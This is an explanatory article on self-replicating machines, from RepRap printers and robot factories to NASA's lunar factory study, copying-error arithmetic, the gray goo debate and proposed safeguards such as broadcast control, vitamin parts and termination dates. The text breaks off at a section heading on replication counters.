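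In *Robotic self-replication*, Lee and Chirikjian (2007) demonstrated a robot that assembled a working replica of itself from six subsystems, in surroundings the researchers had partly arranged to make this easier. A machine that starts with simpler parts has to do more of the work itself. Jones and colleagues describe an earlier machine that Matt Moses built from 16 types of snap-together parts. It needed outside help to finish its copy because its frame wasn't stiff enough.

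The robots that Zhang and colleagues built in 2026 work on an open surface, but a person steers them. The operator also judges by eye whether two modules have joined, since no sensor confirms the magnetic bond. The five new modules that make up the copy are connected the same way whether they are lying flat or folded into a body, so an inspection that checked only the connections would pass an unfinished robot.

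In *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms*, Abdel-Rahman and colleagues (2022) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used blocks that carry power and data as well as weight. The same blocks can form a structure, another robot or a larger robot. Planning software works out when building an extra robot would speed up the job, so it also sets the number of robots. The team demonstrated parts of this process with physical robots and studied larger swarms in simulation. An earlier proposal from the same laboratory reduced the parts list for a self-replicating system to 13 basic types, according to *More Recent Developments*, a book chapter on the history of such machines.

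*Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman et al., 2021) describes "xenobots", small clusters of frog cells that swim using hair-like cilia. In a dish of loose frog stem cells, the clusters push cells into piles, and a large enough pile develops cilia and starts swimming too. Round clusters produced at most two generations, but clusters with a C shape found by computer search reached four. The researchers had to move each generation to a new dish and supply more cells. Xenobots need no motors because their cells already move and develop by themselves, but the xenobots can't make the cells they are built from.

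### A printer that makes some of its own parts

RepRap is a desktop 3D printer that builds objects from layers of melted plastic. Its designers, led by Adrian Bowyer at the University of Bath, gave up on making it independent of people. They compared it to a flower that relies on bees. The printer makes its own plastic parts accurately, and people assemble them in return for the useful things it prints.

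A commercial printer made the plastic parts for the first RepRap. By May 2008, that machine had printed a set for a second one, which worked just as well once assembled. The second machine first printed a belt tensioner for itself, which took about 20 minutes. Owners later began printing sets of parts for other people.

Jones and colleagues report that RepRap makes 48 percent of its own parts, ignoring nuts, bolts and washers. These fasteners account for 73 percent of all the pieces in the machine. If they count, the share falls to 13 percent:

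- 100 pieces − 73 fasteners = 27 other parts
- 13 printed parts ÷ 27 = 48 percent

Printed plastic probably makes up no more than about 20 percent of the printer's weight. The second version weighs 7 kilograms and contains 1.1 litres of printed plastic, which would weigh about 1.4 kilograms if solid. Printing the full set of plastic parts takes roughly 60 to 75 hours at the machine's normal speed.

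Closure of information is also incomplete, because someone has to adjust each new printer with screws, using callipers that the printer can't make. Otherwise, a printer with a crooked frame could make crooked parts for another. The adjustments can make a copy as accurate as its parent, so errors need not build up over generations.

Four RepRaps existed at the start of 2008. Jones and colleagues estimated that there were about 4,500 by 2010, including related printers that could make RepRap parts but few of their own. They could not tell how many had come from another RepRap, so the number of generations is unknown. Their estimate started from sales of electronics kits, which showed that there were at least 3,000 machines. A supplier of a vitamin part can therefore help count replicating machines as well as stop them, although this count missed RepRaps whose owners made their own electronics.

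The Hackaday opinion piece *Getting it right by getting it wrong* (2016) argues that only a tiny percentage of 3D printer owners print another printer, because a mass-produced one costs much less. Price is a weak safeguard against self-copying, since it would stop working if copying a printer became cheaper than buying one.

### Factories where robots help build robots

UBTech, which makes the humanoid that changes its own batteries, opened a factory in Liuzhou, China, on 12 September 2026. The factory has the capacity to make 10,000 industrial humanoids a year, at a rate of one every ten minutes, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026). At that rate, 10,000 robots would take about 208 eight-hour shifts. UBTech sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes*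 (2026), so the factory's capacity is about five times that rate of sales.

The humanoids in the factory mostly move things. According to UBTech's description, reported in *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf* (曹, 2026), two models from the company's Cruzr series, which the factory also produces, load and unload pallets and carry materials. Final assembly uses collaborative arms, powered lifting aids, driverless vehicles and rotating workbenches. Gasgoo adds that the robots work alongside human staff. The humanoids' reported tasks are far from building another humanoid, though UBTech's description doesn't include the share of assembly that people do.

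The carmaker XPeng started its humanoid robot production line on 8 September 2026, and an IRON robot walked off the end by itself. XPeng says it has automated more than 80 percent of the line's core processes, according to Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026). The company decides which processes count as core, and an automated process can still use parts bought from suppliers. The first IRON robots will greet customers, show visitors around and carry small items rather than build more robots.

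In September, XPeng was aiming for mass production by the end of the year. By late November, the target was January 2027, according to *XPeng's IRON Humanoid Is Heading to the Factory Floor* (Faisal, 2026), which gives a full-capacity rate of one robot every two and a half minutes.

At Agile Robots' factory in Munich, robots assemble other robots, including a humanoid. Koetsier (2026), in *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots*, reports that people still handle the trickiest work, such as the hands and final assembly. The company also relies on Chinese supply chains. Its robots may do a larger share of the assembly than UBTech's humanoids, but neither company has published comparable figures.

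Tesla's plans are larger. Richman (2026) reports in *China's Humanoid Robots Are Walking Off The Assembly Line On Their Own* that Elon Musk is aiming for 2027 for the company's Optimus humanoid. Optimus production is ramping up to 20,000 a week, or about a million a year, according to the headline of TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids*, from October 2026. Even at that rate, Optimus would be replicating itself only if the robots also made the next ones.

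### Motors, chips and bearings

Output and automation figures are therefore poor measures of closure. A factory could automate every screw and weld while making none of the parts. This table gives rough estimates for three systems:

| System | Share of parts it makes | Work it does | What it gets from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-module robot built by Zhang and colleagues | 0% (none of the 5 modules) | Collects and folds modules, then separates from the copy, with a person in control | Motors, controllers, batteries and magnets |
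| RepRap printer | 48%, or 13% including fasteners | Prints plastic parts, which people assemble | Motors, electronics, bearings, steel rods, fasteners and plastic |
| UBTech's Liuzhou factory | Probably close to 0% | Moves materials, does some of the assembly | Probably chips, motors, bearings and most other components |

The factory estimate is the least certain. It assumes that components arrive ready-made, because UBTech describes only handling, assembly, testing and storage. If the company makes motors at another site, including that site would raise the figure. Jones and colleagues go further, pointing out that all human engineering could count as one huge machine that copies itself with people's help. A closure figure therefore means little without a clear definition of what the system includes.

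Bearings are probably the easiest of the usual gaps to close. Some RepRap owners replaced the rolling bearings with plain ones, which have no balls or rollers, and this raised the self-made share from 48 to 57 percent. The designers had chosen rolling bearings to make the printer more robust, so the change may have made it less durable.

Motors and electronics are hard for a machine to make for itself. Sells (2009), in *Towards a self manufacturing rapid prototyping machine*, predicted that RepRap could make 67 percent of itself in the near future, and 94 percent with extra tools for printing resin, metal alloy and flexible plastic. Even then, it could not make motors, some electronic components, cable, solenoids or a heating element. A motor needs coils, magnetic material and a shaft that turns freely, while a modern chip needs a specialised factory. The chapter *More Recent Developments*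 reports that the engineer Alex Ellery also sees motors as a key obstacle to building machines from lunar materials. It adds that, as of about 2020, 3D printing could not produce a complete robot without help.

The RepRap team chose cheap components sold worldwide for the parts their printer couldn't make. They rejected inkjet heads partly because manufacturers sometimes fit chips that prevent refilling, and the team didn't want a manufacturer to have control over replication.

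### One defect in thousands of robots

At the Liuzhou factory's stated rate of one robot every ten minutes, a wrongly set screwdriver would put the same defect into 48 robots in an eight-hour shift. UBTech tests each finished robot for more than four hours, so if the line keeps running at full speed, at least 24 robots could have the defect before the first one completes its test.

Faults that develop slowly are worse. If a brake passed the test but began to fail after three months of use, a factory making 10,000 robots a year would have built another 2,500 by then. If the factory also used its own robots as workers, one bad software update sent to both its robots and its customers' robots could disable part of the fleet and reduce the factory's capacity to build replacements on the same day.

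A shared software fault has already caused driverless taxis to repeat an accident. On 11 December 2023, a Waymo taxi in Phoenix, Arizona, hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle. A few minutes later, a second Waymo taxi hit the same truck. Nobody was hurt. Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted how the towed truck would move. A second human driver might have judged the truck differently from the first, but both taxis used the same software. Waymo installed a correction across its fleet between 20 December and 12 January, and in February 2024 it filed a recall of the old software covering 444 vehicles.

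Staged release reduces this danger by sending an update to a few machines first. Suppose a company has 10,000 robots, and a new update causes a dangerous failure once in every 1,000 robot-days (one robot working for one day):

- All 10,000 robots for a week: about 70 failures
- A first group of 100 robots for a week: 0.7 failures on average, with about a 50 percent chance of seeing at least one
- A second group of 1,000 robots for a week: about 7 failures, so the company would almost certainly notice

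Staging is much less useful against rare faults. If the failure happened once in a million robot-days, the first group would have less than a 0.1 percent chance of revealing it in a week, but the full fleet would have one about every 100 days. The test group also has to work in the same conditions as the rest. A hundred robots in tidy warehouses might never encounter the equivalent of a truck facing the wrong way.

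A company also has to decide how quickly to release a correction. Sending it to every robot at once could give the whole fleet a new defect, but a slow release leaves most robots with the old one. Until the correction reaches them, the company could limit the robots' speed or keep them away from the situation that causes the fault.

UBTech gives every robot a serial number linked to its parts, production batches, assembly settings and test results, according to Gasgoo. If a supplier finds that a batch of brakes used in 400 of 10,000 robots is faulty, the company can stop those 400 and leave the rest running. The records don't narrow the search if the fault is in the design or in software that every robot uses.

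Self-repair would make these records harder to maintain. The magnetic bars that Wyder and colleagues tested can move from one robot to another, so a serial number for the whole robot would soon no longer show which parts it contained. Each bar would need its own number, and the robots would have to report every swap. Otherwise, a robot that took a brake from a broken robot could bring a recalled part back into use.

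RepRap has no central record of its printers. Its website invited builders to mark their location on a map, but only a small fraction did, and some placed themselves in the ocean to hide where they were. Owners also changed the design, and one father and son cut their printer from wood. Because the printers vary, they are less likely to all have the same fault. But if the shared design did contain a dangerous fault, the designers could publish a correction but wouldn't know whose printers needed it.

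## Theory of runaway growth and copying errors

In theory, a factory that doubled every working year could outgrow all of human industry within a few decades. The calculation leaves out shortages, breakdowns and mistakes, and including them usually makes growth much slower. But a copying mistake could also remove a limit that had held growth back. Nobody has built any of the self-copying machines in these calculations.

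### Instructions that work twice

An old objection to self-copying machines is that a machine can't contain a complete description of itself, because the description would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever. Von Neumann's scheme avoids this by using the same instructions in two ways. It has four parts:

- a constructor, which builds whatever the instructions describe
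- a copier, which duplicates the instructions without interpreting them
- a controller, which runs the constructor and then the copier, and gives the new machine its own set of instructions
- the instructions, which describe the other three parts

The instructions don't have to describe themselves because the copier duplicates them without interpreting them. Cells similarly read DNA to make proteins and copy it before dividing.

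*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the full report of the 1980 NASA study, describes von Neumann's physical version of a self-replicating machine. The machine sits among loose parts, picks one up, checks whether it is the part the instructions call for, and throws it back if it isn't. Its last instruction is to switch on the finished copy. Von Neumann described this version only informally, and his mathematical proof concerned an imaginary machine on a grid of squares, each in one of 29 possible states.

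The scheme allows inherited changes because the constructor follows whatever it reads. If someone adds a welding torch to the instructions, the next machine will have a torch and the instructions for making one, so its descendants will have torches too. A copying error can spread in the same way. A dent in the parent's arm would not be inherited, because the constructor works from the instructions. Freitas and Gilbreath also discuss machines that copy themselves by inspecting their own bodies. Such a machine might pass on a dent or a makeshift repair.

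### NASA's lunar factory

The NASA team chose a seed of 100 tons partly because four Apollo missions could have landed roughly that much on the Moon. It also assumed a replication time of one year, then checked whether this was plausible. The team estimated that the factory's parts would have a total mass of 63 to 146 tons and that the factory would need 0.5 to 11.5 megawatts of power.

In the first year, five robots would melt lunar soil into paving while others unpacked the machinery and put up a roof of solar cells. After nine annual doublings, the factories would produce 51,200 tons a year. Reaching that output would take 20 calendar years. The team's table allows two for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stop during the two-week lunar night.

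Growth would be faster if the factories worked together. Ten factories building one new factory would finish it in a tenth of a year, and the new one could then help build the next. The team calculated that this would give 12,367 factories after ten working years instead of 512, with a total output of about 1.2 million tons a year.

Closure, the factory's ability to make all of its own parts, was less certain. The team calculated how much soil a factory would have to process to get every element it needed. A design with 18 elements needed 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product, while one with the 84 elements used in American industry needed 2,984 kilograms. These figures cover only the supply of elements, which the factory would still have to turn into motors and microchips.

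The team expected large factories to be fairly easy to control, since each would have a central power supply that a signal from Earth could cut. It was less confident about controlling machines weighing 100 to 10,000 kilograms. It also listed four abilities a machine would probably need to defeat its own off switch: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing its own programs and rebuilding its own hardware. The team did not know whether having all four would be enough. A self-repairing machine already needs some ability to inspect and rebuild itself.

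People could also undermine control. Freitas and Gilbreath expected that if a company sold factories with the ability to replicate removed, a black market would develop in kits for restoring it.

### From one machine to 1.6 million

Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, consider a lunar machine that makes two copies of itself per generation for 13 generations. If no machine fails and all of them keep copying, each machine becomes three in every generation:

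- after one generation: 3
- after two generations: 3 × 3 = 9
- after 13 generations: 3^13 = 1,594,323

Ellery and Eiben instead report about 2 million. Their formula adds the populations at the end of every generation (3 + 9 + 27 and so on, up to 3^13), for a total of 2,391,483. This counts surviving machines more than once. After two generations, for example, nine machines exist, but the formula gives 12 because it counts the three from the previous generation again. The final population is 3^13, or about 1.6 million.

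This difference is small compared with the effect of other assumptions. If a tenth of all machines fail at the end of each generation, the final number falls to about 405,000. Freitas and Merkle also describe a rule under which each machine makes one batch of copies and then stops. With two copies per batch, the total after 13 generations would be 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^13 = 16,383 machines.

### How shortages flatten the curve

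Suppose each new machine needs one imported microchip, and the supplier delivers 10,000 chips per generation. The limit has no effect until the ninth generation, when the machines could build 13,122 copies but have chips for only 10,000. From then on, the population grows by 10,000 each generation.

A limit on the total population has a different effect. Suppose a site has enough space and energy for 100,000 machines, and growth slows as they approach that number. The result is an S-shaped curve, which population biologists call logistic growth. This table compares the three cases, with rounded figures in the last column:

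| Generation | No limit | 10,000 chips per generation | Room for 100,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 729 | 729 | 700 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 6,561 | 6,200 |
| 9 | 19,683 | 16,561 | 16,400 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 26,561 | 37,100 |
| 11 | 177,147 | 36,561 | 63,900 |
| 12 | 531,441 | 46,561 | 84,200 |
| 13 | 1,594,323 | 56,561 | 94,100 |

With the chip limit, it no longer matters how fast the machines can copy themselves. But the limit works only if the supplier doesn't increase deliveries to meet demand and the machines can't find another source of chips. Growth also looks the same with or without the limit until the eighth generation, so early figures would not show whether a limit exists.

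Geometry can also slow growth. If square factories stand side by side, those in the middle eventually have no free ground next to them, so only those at the edge can expand. For one such layout, Freitas and Merkle give the number of factories after n copying cycles as 2n² − 6n + 8. After 13 cycles there are 268 factories, whereas unrestricted doubling would give 8,192. The NASA team pointed out that factories could overcome this limit by carrying materials through the built-up area or rearranging themselves.

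### Errors in the instructions

If each bit of the instructions has a probability u of being copied wrongly, the chance of copying all L bits correctly is (1 − u)^L. For a billion bits and one error in ten billion, this is:

(1 − 0.0000000001)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.905

About one copy in ten therefore contains at least one new error. Copies also inherit earlier errors, so if errors never stopped a machine from copying itself, about 57 percent of the 1.6 million machines would have at least one.

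Longer instructions make perfect copies much rarer. The NASA team estimated that describing its seed factory would take 272 billion bits. At the same error rate, each copy would contain 27 errors on average, and practically none would be perfect.

Ellery and Eiben put the error rate for copying human DNA at about one in 100 million. They write that space systems routinely achieve one in a billion, and suggest aiming for one in a million billion. At that rate, making all 1.6 million machines with a billion bits of instructions each would produce one or two errors in total. With NASA's longer instructions, the total would be about 430.

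A machine can reduce errors by storing three copies of its instructions and taking a majority vote on each bit. If each bit in each copy has an independent one-in-ten-billion chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong for about three bits in a hundred billion billion. But voting cannot fix a mistake in the original instructions. Every machine would inherit that mistake, no matter how accurately the instructions were copied.

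### Would the machines evolve?

Copying errors can lead to evolution only if some of them leave a working machine that can pass them on. Those errors must also affect how many copies the machine makes, so that some versions become more common than others.

Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection* (2009) quotes a summary of an argument by Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about molecular machines. He argues that a system that can evolve must tolerate substantial changes to one part without matching changes elsewhere, and must remain competitive after each change. In his view, manufactured machines mostly fail the first condition. If an error makes one gear larger, for example, it may no longer mesh with the next, and the machine stops. A growing animal tolerates such changes better, because its muscles and blood vessels can grow to fit a slightly longer bone.

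Foresight Institute's *Organic vs machine evolution* replies that evolution takes place in the genome rather than the physical body. A rigid machine could therefore evolve if small changes to its instructions often produced other workable designs. For example, if one number sets the diameter of both a shaft and its hole, an error in that number would change both, and the parts would still fit. Whether a machine can evolve thus depends partly on how engineers write its instructions.

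Whether copying errors lead to evolution depends on the amount of variation and selection. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* quotes Perry Metzger's prediction that selection will continue wherever competitors for limited resources can pass on their characteristics, but objects that such questions need quantitative answers. For example, a slight advantage has little time to spread in thirteen generations.

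The larger danger may be an error that removes an instruction. Freitas and Gilbreath worried about a factory that neglected its other work to copy itself. Suppose ordinary factories spend half their time on useful products and grow in number by 50 percent a year. One factory in a thousand has lost the instruction to make products and doubles every year. Its descendants would equal the ordinary factories in number after about 24 years, even if no part of the factory had improved.

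A similar calculation applies to a replication counter. Suppose an error in any of 100 bits would disable it, and one bit in ten billion is copied wrongly. The chance of the counter failing is then one in 100 million per copy, but about 1.6 percent across 1.6 million copies, and a single failure could be enough to start runaway growth.

Ellery and Eiben suggest that engineers might design instructions so that any error stops replication. They cite experiments with Avida, a program in which digital organisms copy themselves and evolve, showing that some replicators can have this property. A physical machine would need the same property in the part of its instructions that limits copying.

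### The gray goo argument

"Gray goo" is a hypothetical mass of microscopic machines that consume living things to make copies of themselves. In the 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, Drexler warned that tough artificial bacteria could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The argument is that such machines could copy themselves quickly, get carbon and energy from living matter, and spread faster than people could respond.

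Freitas (2000) calculated in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* that if a machine of about 70 million atoms could copy itself every 100 seconds, its descendants could in theory convert the carbon in all living things into more copies in about two hours. By comparison, the fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes to divide.

The machines would also have to travel, and wind would take about a month to spread them around the world from one place. Releasing them at a million evenly spaced sites would cut this to 40 minutes, but somebody would have to do that deliberately.

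Energy is a more serious limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of these machines would release about 100 megajoules of heat. If they worked slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C, they would need about 20 months to finish. Faster machines would produce more heat and be easier to detect. Very slow ones would have to remove living matter faster than it regrows, which Freitas estimated would mean more than 0.4 to 10 percent a year.

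This result depends heavily on how much heat the machines waste. Freitas calculated that if they released only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, the final doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the water around them, though no known design could release so little heat. McCluskey objects that the machines could first cut living things into pieces and release most of the chemical energy later. That way, they could destroy the biosphere before producing much of the heat that Freitas relies on for a warning. Even a 20-month warning would help only if people had a way to stop the machines.

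An accident of this kind also seems unlikely because the machine would need several difficult abilities at once. Freitas and Merkle quote the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which lists moving through the environment, withstanding chemicals and ultraviolet light, storing and following a full set of plans, breaking down varied materials, and building new machines. A small fabricator that works only while plugged into a factory would not have all of these abilities.

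By 2004 Drexler no longer considered accidental runaway the main worry. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) wrote that systems that don't replicate themselves offer a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture at the molecular scale, and that fear of gray goo had distracted people from more serious issues, including strategic competition. Drexler still thought that someone could build dangerous replicators, though it would be very difficult and there would be little incentive to do it. But people sometimes build destructive things, such as computer viruses, without a commercial reason. Drexler's argument therefore suggests that an accident is much less likely, without ruling out deliberate misuse.

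### A metallurgist's objection

Self-copying space probes raise the opposite question of whether replication could work at all. Freitas and Gilbreath cite a study estimating that such probes, starting from one, could explore the whole galaxy in less than a million years. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, argues that this estimate takes too little account of how a probe would turn rock into parts.

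The first difficulty is separating useful elements from the rest of the rock. Factories on Earth use gravity, water and air for this, which are scarce or missing on an asteroid. Readers replied that a probe could spin to imitate gravity, and that some asteroids already contain metallic iron and nickel. These metals would help with structural parts but would not supply everything a probe needs.

Furnaces are harder because their linings must withstand great heat, and making a lining requires another hot furnace. One reader suggested melting metal in space without a container. Another recalled a chemist who had worked on the lining problem and thought it could be solved within a decade or two. Marinko wants to see a detailed plan of every process and material involved, which these general suggestions do not provide.

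Marinko also argues that the few percent of parts a probe can't make are the hardest to make, and adds wire insulation to the usual examples of chips and bearings. Many asteroids contain carbon compounds that could plausibly provide raw material for plastic insulation.

Chips are a much bigger obstacle. Ellery and Eiben propose replacing them on the Moon with vacuum tubes, which need only a few materials, including tungsten, nickel and glass. But tubes are bulky, and even a modest processor has about 2,200 logic gates, so the team plans to use simpler circuits modelled on nerve cells. It has made a two-neuron circuit that steers a small robot around obstacles but has not yet 3D-printed a working vacuum tube. The approach might eventually remove the need for a chip factory, but the resulting machine would probably be much less capable.

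Marinko's last objection is that a probe might wear out while travelling for tens of thousands of years, and engineers have only about 50 years of experience with machines in deep space. Readers suggested protecting probes with ice, which would reduce radiation damage but not stop glues, seals and solder from deteriorating. Age also matters after arrival, because a population of probes dies out if each one takes ten years to make a copy but lasts only eight.

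The broadest reply to Marinko's objections is that life already copies itself from simple materials. This proves that physics allows self-replication, but organisms do it without steel furnaces or microchips. The objections are therefore strong against a metal probe that must make everything itself, but weaker against a lunar factory, which could import the parts that are hardest to make from Earth and would not have to survive an interstellar journey.

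### How fast industry could double

Estimates of how long a factory would take to produce its own weight range from minutes to a year, largely because they assume different technologies:

| Proposed system | Time to make its own weight | Main assumption | Time for 20 doublings, if it could copy itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's lunar factory | 1 working year | It makes everything it needs from lunar soil | 20 working years |
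| Space factory cited by Freitas and Gilbreath | Less than 6 days | Only metal products count | Less than 4 months |
| Molecular factory cited by Freitas | About 17 minutes | Machines can build complex products molecule by molecule | About 6 hours |

Twenty doublings would turn one factory into about a million. The six-day figure is the easiest to misread, because it is the time a factory takes to make its own weight in metal, not to build a second factory. NASA's one-year figure is for building a complete second factory, but the team assumed it at the start.

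How fast robot-built industry on Earth could grow depends on how much work a complete copy takes. Suppose a robot works 6,000 hours a year, and building another robot, along with its share of mines, factories and power stations, takes 6,000 hours of robot work. If the robots did nothing else, their number could double in a year. If they spent half their time making goods for people, their number would grow by 50 percent a year and take about 1.7 years to double.

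A shortage of parts could slow growth further. If every robot needed new chips and chip production grew by only 20 percent a year, the number of robots could not keep growing faster than that. The number would take about 3.8 years to double, even if the robots could assemble one another in a few hours.

Heat also eventually limits growth. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) uses simple models to examine how long-term exponential growth in technology would affect an Earth-like planet. Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. Humanity now uses roughly 20 trillion watts. If that doubled every year, within seven years it would reach 1 percent of the sunlight that warms the Earth. The extra heat alone would warm the surface by about 0.7°C, and three more doublings would raise this to more than 5°C. Solar power would add less heat, because much of the sunlight it uses would have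 warmed the ground anyway.

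## Designs for stopping replication

A machine needs instructions, materials and working equipment to copy itself, so a designer can stop it by withholding any of them. Other safeguards limit how often or how long a fully equipped machine can copy itself. Many of these ideas appear in the Foresight Guidelines, a set of voluntary rules for molecular nanotechnology that the Foresight Institute published in 2000. Nobody has tested any of them on a machine that copies itself from raw materials, because no such machine exists. Biologists have, however, tested kill switches in engineered bacteria.

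### Broadcast control

Under broadcast control, a central computer holds the building plans and sends them one small step at a time. Freitas and Merkle describe many simple constructors all following the same transmission, with commands as basic as moving an arm one nanometre to the left. They compare this to a living cell, whose nucleus sends instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins. If the signal stops, a constructor cannot finish its copy because it never received the rest of the plan. The NASA team that designed the lunar factory noted that workers on Earth could control the factory in a similar way.

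Stopping the broadcast only stops replication if the machines don't keep what they receive. A machine that recorded a whole transmission could replay it after the transmitter stopped, so designers would have to limit each machine's memory to a few commands. Someone else could also set up a transmitter and send their own commands. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, a later version of the rules, suggests encrypting the broadcast, but then anyone who stole the key could command the machines. A mistake in the broadcast would also reach every machine at once, giving them all the same defect.

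Distance also delays remote control. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so an operator on Earth would see the result of a command after about 2.6 seconds, which is slow but workable. A probe at another star would wait years for each reply.

Another option is to store the full instructions in the machine but lock them until an outside signal arrives. This needs much less communication, but a faulty lock would be enough to let the machine copy itself.

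### Vitamin parts

In the molecular assembler that Freitas and Merkle designed, withholding a vitamin part can stop copying without stopping useful work. The assembler can make products from carbon and hydrogen alone, but to build another assembler it also needs 30 atoms each of silicon and tin (or a similar element) for the tips of the new machine's tools. These atoms arrive in a special molecule dissolved in the surrounding fluid, which the operator can leave out to prevent copying.

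However, each copy needs only about a dozen of these molecules. If their molecular weight is 500, one milligram is enough for about 100 million billion copies. It would be very hard for a supplier to notice that such a small amount was missing. A vitamin part that weighs several kilograms, such as a motor, is much easier to count.

A vitamin part also stops being a safeguard if the machine can find it elsewhere. The Foresight Institute therefore recommends using substances that don't exist in any natural environment. This prevents machines from finding the part by accident, but people could still smuggle it in, and machines could stockpile it. If a group of machines has 20 spare chips when deliveries stop, and each copy needs one, it can make 20 more copies.

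### Withholding salt and metals on the Moon

Ellery and Eiben worked out two such supplies for their proposed lunar machine. Sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon, so the machines would depend on salt shipped from Earth. Tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium would come from asteroid material mined at the lunar south pole. Withholding either supply would block several essential components:

| Supply | Components that need it |
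|---|---|
| Salt from Earth | Motor magnets, light sensors, clear glass, pressure sensors, silicone plastics and oils, soil binder, drilling mud |
| Metals from the south pole | Motor magnets, light sensors, tool steel, cathodes for vacuum tubes, two alloys used in electrical parts |

Without salt, the machines also couldn't renew the materials they use to extract metal from rock. People on Earth would control one supply and a site on the Moon would control the other, so both controls would be less likely to fail together. If each had an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of both failing would be 1 in 10,000. But if the same radio command closed both supplies, a single broken receiver could disable both controls.

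Neither measure would switch off machines that already exist, and the salt would take time to run out. The factory would use much of it to make chemicals such as hydrochloric acid, which it would recover and reuse. If the machines lost 5 percent of their salt in each production cycle, about half would remain after 13 cycles. New machines would need more salt, so growth would probably slow before production did. Better recycling would make the factory cheaper to supply but delay the effect of cutting off its salt.

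Ellery and Eiben warn that the supply depots would become bottlenecks as the population grew. In their plan for 13 generations with two copies per machine, the last generation would add 1,062,882 machines. If this took a year and each new machine needed one delivery, a single depot would have to send out a delivery about every 30 seconds. A machine at the equator would also be about 2,700 kilometres from the metals at the pole. More depots would shorten the queues and journeys, but people would have more stockpiles to guard and more sites to close in an emergency.

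The salt measure is specific to the Moon. Ellery and Eiben point out that it would not work on Mars, so each destination would need its own study of what is scarce there.

### One factory for all copies

A stricter approach is to let only one factory make new machines. In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, Phoenix and Treder (2003) propose a fairly large, self-contained and centrally controlled manufacturing system whose internal machines could not work alone. Jacobstein compares a machine removed from such a factory to a light bulb taken out of its socket.

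Ellery and Eiben discuss a version called EvoSphere, from research on robots that evolve. Software can combine robot designs freely, but only one production centre can build the bodies. New robots learn to use their bodies in a "nursery", and only the designs of those that work as intended may be copied. Operators can stop all reproduction by closing the production centre, although existing robots would keep running.

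Ellery and Eiben rejected central production as impractical for the Moon because the number of machines would no longer grow exponentially. A plant making 10,000 robots a year, like UBTech's in Liuzhou, would take about 160 years to build the 1.6 million machines that their plan could produce in 13 generations. More factories would speed this up, but if the robots could build them without permission, central production would no longer limit the number of robots.

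### Encrypted instructions and error correction

Encryption can prevent a copying error from producing a slightly different machine that still works. The Foresight Guidelines recommend encrypting a replicator's instructions so that any error turns the whole blueprint into noise. The machine stores the encrypted file and decrypts it before building. With many ordinary encryption methods, a wrong bit in the stored file damages only one bit or a short block of the result, so designers would have to choose a method that treats the whole file as a unit.

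The machine should also check the decrypted instructions before it starts, or it could waste material following meaningless ones. Freitas and Merkle describe using a checksum, a number computed from the instructions, as an activation key. If the checksum is wrong, the machine stops construction, marks itself for disposal, or destroys itself. This fails if the checking mechanism is faulty. Encryption also doesn't limit the number of accurate copies, so a machine with correct instructions could keep copying itself forever.

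Error-correcting codes repair mistakes instead of making them fatal. Ellery and Eiben point to a code used on spacecraft that adds 32 check symbols to every 223 symbols of data and can repair up to 16 wrong symbols in each block. Error correction can be combined with scrambling if the machine repairs the stored file before unscrambling it, so that only damage beyond repair turns the instructions into noise.

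Error correction takes up extra memory. The spacecraft standard adds a second code that doubles the number of bits, so each bit of instructions needs about 2.3 bits of storage. A modern chip could easily store the extra bits, but Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, proposes magnetic core memory, a 1950s technology that needs a small magnetic ring for each bit. Core memory resists radiation, and the machines could make it from lunar materials.

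Ellery gives the memory's density in the 1960s as about a million bits per cubic metre. At that density, the 272 billion bits that NASA estimated for its seed factory would fill 272,000 cubic metres, even before error correction. A denser read-only version would still need about 109,000 cubic metres, more than 40 Olympic swimming pools. Ellery notes that modern manufacturing might make the memory denser but calls this conjectural. The lunar machine would therefore need much denser memory or much shorter instructions.

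Both methods protect only stored information, and some defects can spread without changing it. Freitas and Merkle quote Chris Phoenix's warning that a badly built robot arm might make the same fault more likely in the arms it builds. They also quote Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares this to prion diseases, in which a misshapen protein makes others misshapen. Checking new parts against a gauge that the machine didn't make could catch such a defect even though the instructions contain no errors.

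Ellery and Eiben would also prevent the machines from learning by fixing the connection strengths in their neural networks. They acknowledge that manufactured circuits vary slightly and need some adjustment, which conflicts with this rule. A machine's behaviour can also change even when its connections are fixed. LocoFormer, the controller that let a robot walk after it lost its lower legs, adapts by using its memory of recent movements.

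### Termination dates

The Foresight Guidelines also suggest programming a termination date into each device. If every copy inherits the same calendar date, the whole population should stop at once. Giving each new machine a fresh lifespan is much less effective. If every machine makes one copy a year and stops after five years, the population eventually grows by about 97 percent a year, compared with 100 percent if none stopped.

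A stop date requires a clock that nobody can reset and that keeps running after a power failure. An error could also change the date from 2040 to 2140 and be copied into later machines. Even a correct date could arrive during a dangerous task, so the machine would need to reach a safe state before stopping.

### Replication counters

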